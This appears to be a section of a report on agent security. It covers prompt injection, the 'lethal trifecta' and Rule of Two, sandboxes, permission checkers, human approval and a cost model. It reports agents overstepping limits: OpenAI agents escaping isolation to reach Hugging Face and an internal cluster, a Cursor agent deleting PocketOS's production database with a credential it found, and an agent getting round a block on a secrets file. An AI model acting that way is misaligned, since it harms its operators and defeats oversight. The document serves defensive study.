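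Leaked information is different because the company cannot take it back once a stranger has read it. A delay can help, but only if somebody is watching outgoing mail. If the mail system holds contracts for ten minutes, an employee may have time to cancel one.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends human approval for actions where mistakes could do serious harm, including sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. It says requests to delete logs should also wait for approval.

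People don't always catch dangerous commands when asked to approve an agent's actions. Willison reports a test by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent that asked for permission as it worked. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic said Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews commands, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

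The result is a good reason not to ask for approval every few minutes, although Anthropic was promoting auto mode and developers in a paid study may take less care than employees protecting their own company. An employee who sees two requests a week, each showing the contract and the recipient, is more likely to notice something wrong.

### Untrusted input, private data and outside communication

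Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The company assistant has all three, because it can access private contracts, read emails that may contain an attacker's instructions and send the contracts out with its mail tool.

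People can create this combination by accident when they install several tools that each seem reasonable alone. A single tool can also create it, and Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public bug reports written by strangers, open private repositories and publish proposed code changes. He thinks users who combine tools can stay safe only by avoiding the trifecta, since no vendor controls the whole set of tools.

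Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means doing something with lasting effects, such as deleting a file or placing an order. Meta says that if a task needs all three properties, the agent must be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule is modeled on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which concerns browser code that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

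Meta's rule differs from the trifecta mainly in that it covers damage as well as theft. If a malicious email tells the assistant to delete code, no private data leaves the company, so the trifecta does not describe the attack. Meta's rule does, because deletion changes state. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025).

The table shows how the company could remove each property from its assistant.

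| Property removed | Possible design | Work the assistant can no longer do | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Read mail only from colleagues | Answer customers | A colleague's hijacked account sends an instruction |
| Sensitive access | Read new customer mail but no contracts, code or old mail | Look up a customer's contract | The assistant sends false promises or spam |
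| Changes and outside communication | Save drafts for an employee to send | Reply without an employee | A draft contains false information |

The middle row shows a weakness in the rule. Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marked combining untrusted input with changing state as safe, even though an agent can do damage without access to private data. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' messages and can post on the company's public page could publish a scam.

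Splitting the work between sessions can preserve more of the assistant's usefulness. One session might read a customer's email and return only a bug number, which another session uses to look up the bug. Like the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, a bug number cannot contain a hidden instruction. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration within a session. For example, the agent could read the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

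These session limits address prompt injection. An attacker who runs code through the converter can ignore them if both sessions use the same machine and credentials. The limits also would not stop the malicious mail tool, which could copy a message even if the assistant had never read any untrusted text. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against every threat to agents.

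It can also be hard to tell whether an agent can communicate with outsiders. In May 2026 Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. As in EchoLeak, images in those messages could leak data when they loaded, in this case by sending an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

Willison considers outside communication the easiest of the three to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released to eligible personal and business accounts in June 2026, which limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's security chief said the mode sacrifices some functionality and is meant for people at higher risk.

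Newer models may make the rule less necessary. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested. Older agents did far worse, but even if all 720 attempts were independent, the result could not rule out a success rate of about 0.4%. Attempts at the same scenario probably were not independent, which makes the result less certain. Even a low success rate could matter, because an attacker can try thousands of companies.

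Willison wanted more independent confirmation and suggested a harder case, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package before running the tests. The second package steals data, but a reviewer could not tell that from the command alone. Limiting the data and credentials on the agent's machine would help even if the reviewer approved the command.

### Flaws in the protective layer

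Sandboxes, firewalls and credential services are software, so they can have zero-days too. Attackers have used such flaws to escape from containers and virtual machines, and AI can now look for new ones cheaply. Protective layers can also fail without a bug in the isolation software. Antigravity's file tools would not open a file that held secret keys, but the agent found a way to read it through the command line.

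*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a more serious failure at OpenAI, in which no outside attacker was directing the agents. During internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards turned off, agents in separate sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with each other and make internet requests that the network rules should have prevented. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

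The paper argues that this does not prove containment impossible, because the package service broke established principles. The service could make requests that the agents were not allowed to make themselves, and it gave supposedly isolated agents a shared place to write. This explanation is fair, and perfectly implemented isolation would have held. But the explanation is less reassuring about future systems, because OpenAI's engineers had every reason to implement isolation well and still missed the gap.

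An isolation boundary is more likely to hold if it is small. A virtual machine that accepts one file and returns text offers an attacker fewer ways out than one connected to a package service, a shared disk and an administration tool. People can also test a small boundary more thoroughly. Years of use and testing by others help too, because they expose flaws, although they cannot show that no flaw remains.

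Layers of defense help when an attacker needs a different flaw to get past each one. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past the sandbox and the same chance of getting past the firewall. If the two chances are independent, the attacker gets past both one time in a hundred. If AI raises each chance to one in two, the attacker gets past both one time in four. If both layers rely on the same kernel, one flaw might defeat both, and the second layer would then add little.

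A narrow credential is a good second layer because the repository enforces the credential's limits on another machine. An attacker who escapes the sandbox with a read-only credential still cannot change the repository's code unless there is a more powerful credential on the host machine or the repository has a flaw.

### Official advice on agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the company assistant, which reads private mail and contracts. The company could start with an assistant that drafts answers from public documentation, then add access gradually, as the agencies also suggest. OpenAI is more willing to let agents do sensitive work if independent controls limit the harm. It sells agents, so it has a commercial reason to give that advice, but its recommendations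 on credentials and isolation largely match the agencies'.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations responding to a US government request for comments on agent security broadly agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten lists scoped credentials, least privilege, and monitoring with rollback among the most common requests.

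NIST plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls for both single agents and groups of agents. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, uses the US government's new name for AI. In October 2026, the only draft available there was an outline for predictive AI, so companies that want detailed NIST controls for agents will have to wait.

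## Trade-offs between enforcement and detection

A company that enforces a policy does not need to recognise an attack, but it must know what the assistant should be allowed to do. That can be hard to write down, and mistakes either allow harmful actions or block useful ones. Detection requires fewer decisions in advance, but it limits the damage only if somebody can respond in time.

### Knowing what the agent should do

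*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with phone apps. An Android app has a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at install time. An agent's tasks depend on what its user asks for next, and documents it reads may add instructions. It can also combine tools in new ways, open any web address and take any number of steps, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. Default denial blocks unlisted actions, but the company then has to predict all the legitimate ones.

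Users also leave out much of what a policy would need. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks. In each product, a language model called a permission checker approved or blocked actions on the user's behalf. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Only the user's own files were in scope under the answer key, but the agent proposed deleting somebody else's and the checker approved. Overall, the checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex.

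Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result. When the researchers added a sentence stating the missing rules to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using a stronger model as the checker had not reliably helped. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

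The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, and the added rules came from its answer key, so they were complete and correct. The experiment is good evidence that clear rules are valuable, but a company has no answer key and has to work out the rules itself.

### Turning written instructions into rules

The company could have a language model translate its written instructions into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that existing systems usually do this without validating the result. A translation is correct if it leads to the same decision as the original text in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because words such as "sensitive" are ambiguous.

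Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a translation system with two kinds of checks. It works in four steps:

1. Software reads the tool definitions and produces a schema, which specifies the actions and data that rules can refer to.
2. A language model drafts rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, using the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and any written policies.
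3. A conventional program looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect.
4. Other language-model calls judge whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. The first model revises the draft if either check finds a problem.

Mondl and colleagues tested their system on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. Other researchers had written an 88-rule safety policy for the benchmark and turned 23 of the rules into checks by hand. The new system covered more of the policy than those checks did. Its Cedar rules blocked 42 of 49 recorded runs in which prompts were meant to provoke violations and the agent was already subject to the handwritten checks. Mondl and colleagues also had a model copy restrictions from the earlier researchers' software, so not all the Cedar rules came from the written policy.

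The rules also blocked 253 of the 259 benign runs that tried to change a record, across three versions of the agent's tools. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of broad coverage. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before changing anything. The runs were recordings, so the agent could not respond to a block. A live agent might have asked for confirmation and carried on. The test did not measure usefulness, so it does not show whether a clinic could work with these rules. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly narrow policies can make an agent so much less useful that developers switch the protection off.

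The conventional program in step 3 can verify that the rules are consistent, but only the language models in step 4 check whether they are the right rules. That leaves most of the translation problem unsolved. However, people can read and correct Cedar rules. With explicit rules, the company can also remove a permission without allowing anything the policy already prohibited, as long as it changes nothing else.

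### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can do serious harm without exceeding its permissions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database this way on 24 April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential failed to match. The agent searched for another and found one in an unrelated file. Using that credential, it took nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

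Railway's systems accepted the request because the credential was valid. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the credential had the broadest access available. Crane says PocketOS had created it only to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. He also says Railway offered no narrower credentials. Abdelwahab says it did, but that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. A credential restricted to web domains would have prevented the deletion even if nobody had predicted what the agent would do.

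The agent's instructions told it never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. As in Palumbo and colleagues' test of a written warning against leaks, nothing outside the model enforced this instruction. The agent later wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence about why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't describe the real cause.

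Detection alone would not have stopped the deletion, because nobody could have responded to an alert within nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. He would have had 48 hours to cancel a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the agent used an older API that deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that API.

Railway restored PocketOS's data from backups within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive contacting Crane, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). By then the disruption had lasted about 30 hours. Customers had arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of, and Crane had spent a day reconstructing bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

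Sometimes the harmful command is the one the user requested. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also overwrote some of the project's source code. In another, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both. Like Tether, the researchers' system first ran each command in isolation, then gave the reviewer a short report of the effects. The report was enough to justify blocking both commands.

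### A simple cost model

Whether to rely on detection or blocking depends partly on how much damage occurs before anyone can respond. A rough model of the yearly costs is:

Detection: A·L·[m + (1 − m)·r] + N·a·h

Blocking: A·L·u + N·f·b + W

In the detection formula, the company bears the full loss from attacks the detector misses and a share r of the loss from those it catches. It also pays staff to handle false alarms. With blocking, it bears the loss from attacks the policy permits and the costs of wrongly blocked tasks and writing the policy. The values below are illustrative, not measured.

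| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Attacks a year | 2 |
| L | Loss from one attack if nothing limits it | £20,000 |
| m | Share of attacks the detector misses | 20% |
| r | Share of the loss that occurs before a response | 50% |
| N | Harmless tasks a year | 20,000 |
| a | Share of harmless tasks that cause a false alarm | 1% |
| h | Cost of handling a false alarm | £5 |
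| u | Share of attacks the policy permits | 20% |
| f | Share of harmless tasks wrongly blocked | 3% |
| b | Cost of a wrongly blocked task | £10 |
| W | Yearly cost of writing and updating the policy | £4,000 |

- Detection: £40,000 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) + £1,000 = £25,000
- Blocking: £40,000 × 0.2 + £6,000 + £4,000 = £18,000

If staff could respond after only 10% of the loss, detection would cost £12,200 and be the better choice. The two methods cost the same when r is about 28%.

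When a secret leaves within seconds, r is close to 1. Setting r to 1 turns the bracket in the detection formula into m + (1 − m), which equals 1 for any m. Even a detector that caught every attack would then prevent no loss, and the company in this example would pay £41,000, which is £1,000 more than without a detector. This is a reason to block the malicious message, because the company cannot recall a contract that a stranger has read. Detection can still help with a stolen credential if the company can revoke it before the thief uses it.

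The conclusion can change with the other values. With r at 50%, blocking becomes the more expensive option once it wrongly stops more than 6.5% of harmless tasks. At Tether's rate of 4.7%, blocking would still be slightly cheaper, at £21,400. If attacks came only once every two years and r were 100%, the company would lose £10,000 a year with no control and pay £12,000 a year with blocking.

A is probably the hardest value to estimate. If a policy rule also stops an agent's own mistakes, A should include them, since the PocketOS incident had no attacker. The shares m and u can rise as attackers learn what gets through. The model is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for producing a budget.

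### When blocking helps agents succeed

In the model, a blocked task counts as a loss, but a block can also save a task from failing, as FORGE's rules did for a simulated airline. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) also used a simulated airline in *Reason Less, Verify More*. The airline's tools carried out any correctly formatted request, even one that broke its written policy. For example, an agent could cancel a non-refundable booking and get no error message. Of the failures they observed, 78% were silent in this way.

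Four deterministic checks compared each change the agent proposed with the booking database before the change ran. If a check rejected the change, the agent received the reason and could try something else. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, attempted 50 tasks five times each. With the checks, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A second experiment with 15 new attempts at each task gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

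The checks helped most when the user misled the agent. In one task, the user gave false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy prohibited. A check could use the database instead of the user's claims. Two of the models tested handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them.

The checks varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation check fired 161 times and was right every time, while the baggage check was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with almost all of the improvement. But removing it from a five-check version lowered success by only 2 points, so some of the 12-point gain is hard to explain. The researchers also wrote the checks using the same tasks they tested them on, and did not try repeating the rules in the prompt instead. The explanation given with each rejection may have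 accounted for part of the gain.

Checks did not improve success in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced its rules. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be due to chance, although a mistake in one check also blocked some valid corrections. With the newer GPT-5.2, the airline checks raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that experiment only once.

More general restrictions can lower agents' success rates and raise their costs. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under ordinary company security controls. The strictest setting limited network access to a list of 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator privileges. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and average costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Agents that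 hit a restriction usually built elaborate workarounds rather than giving up, and many ran out of time or produced a wrong answer.

The policy made seven of the tasks impossible by prohibiting something they required. On the remaining 82, the losses were smaller, at 2.4 to 13.5 points. Most of that loss came from 32 tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the policy. On the other 50, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. The company could replay a sample of its assistant's past work under a proposed policy to see which jobs would fail.

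The two studies are compatible. Reddy and colleagues' checks mostly stopped actions that would have made the task fail anyway, and returned an explanation to the agent. Davidovich and colleagues' restrictions also blocked many ordinary ways of completing a task, and gave the agents only system errors. A specific rule with a clear explanation is therefore likely to interfere less with ordinary tasks than a general restriction, but it covers fewer kinds of attack.

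### Human approval

When no rule settles a case, the monitor can ask a person. This adds judgement that the policy lacks, but people are slow and often approve almost everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which most developers approved dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted. Participants refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

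A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the permission request gave too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do to the files.

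Better information helps reviewers, but it takes longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review requests that could look harmless on their own. In one example, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the full invoice data into a new file and asked to send that file, much like the contract copied to agenda.pdf.

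| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers may have been more suspicious than an employee who rarely sees an attack. At these speeds, an employee who reviewed 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes on short descriptions or 55 minutes on the organised version. The automated reviewer in *Shall We Approve?* was much faster, taking a median of 3.2 seconds, and its model calls cost about two cents per task.

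Letting users set rules in advance does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. A second group, who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, blocked only about 40% of them.

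The second group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They answered an average of 10.9 questions instead of 18, but saved little time overall because setting the rules also took time. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group that set rules, so assignment was not fully random.

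People may pay more attention to a plan than to individual commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they may reject many plans because they are poor rather than dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan instead of one on each step. That would reduce interruptions, but a monitor would still have to make sure the agent kept to the plan.

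### What only detection provides

A company that cannot detect harm after it happens would never learn that its policy permits too much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In one entry, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic tested its automated checker on 52 real cases that employees had refused or reviewers had flagged afterwards.

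The checker missed 17% of these actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Yang and colleagues found the same lack of stated limits, and Anthropic could identify it here only because somebody had collected the failures.

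Reviewing records also exposes rules that block too much. Reddy and colleagues had to check each rejection against the correct solution to learn that the baggage check was nearly always wrong. Such mistakes may never appear in a list of security incidents, because the only sign is work the agent failed to do.

After an attack, the company needs to know which files the assistant opened, where it sent them and which credentials it used. The monitor's log of permitted and blocked actions can show some of this, but not if the attacker bypassed the monitor through the document converter. Separate records from the mail provider and the code repository would help, particularly if the assistant cannot alter them. Recovery also depends on outside records. At PocketOS, Crane used payments and calendar entries to rebuild some bookings before Railway recovered the database.

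Records can also help compare controls. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so auto mode may not explain the difference.

### Combining the two

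The cost model suggests blocking actions whose harm can't be undone and using detection where there is time to respond. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar system that sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage. The system first applies rules that always block, then rules that always allow, and refers everything else to a person.

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated checker reviews most of the actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. The agent can read files and edit the current project without a check, because version control can undo bad edits. The checker is designed never to approve sending secrets to outsiders. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way, so a false block usually requires only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes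 over the approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The company assistant could follow a similar scheme:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Control before the action | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Yes | Allow | Review a sample |
| Propose a code change | Yes | Allow, but not in the main code | Test and review before merging |
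| Delete a customer record | Yes, for 30 days | Allow, with delayed deletion | Alert if the number is unusual |
| Send a contract outside the company | No | Block unless the recipient may read it | Keep a record of the file and recipient |
| Delete backups | No | Always block | Alert on every attempt |

Normal work should never involve an attempt to delete backups, so an alert about one is unlikely to be a false alarm, even though attacks are rare. Blocking therefore also helps detection, because a blocked action can be an early sign that somebody has taken control of the assistant.

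Adding detection to blocking can also save money. In the earlier example, attacks that the policy permits cost £8,000 a year. If the detector works as well on them as on other attacks, it cuts that loss to £4,800 and adds £1,000 in false alarms, so the combined cost falls from £18,000 to £15,800. But attacks that follow the policy may be harder to detect. With r still at 50%, the detector would cost more than it saved if it missed more than three-quarters of them.

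A company can sometimes make an action reversible instead of blocking it. Railway, for example, now delays deletions by 48 hours, so a customer who notices one within ten minutes loses almost nothing, as long as the agent cannot cancel the delay.

The company has to judge reversibility by what an action does, because a command's name can be misleading. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it deleted production data, and the deployment tool in *Shall We Approve?* overwrote source code. If nobody knows whether the company can undo an action, the monitor should treat it as irreversible until somebody has tested it on a copy.
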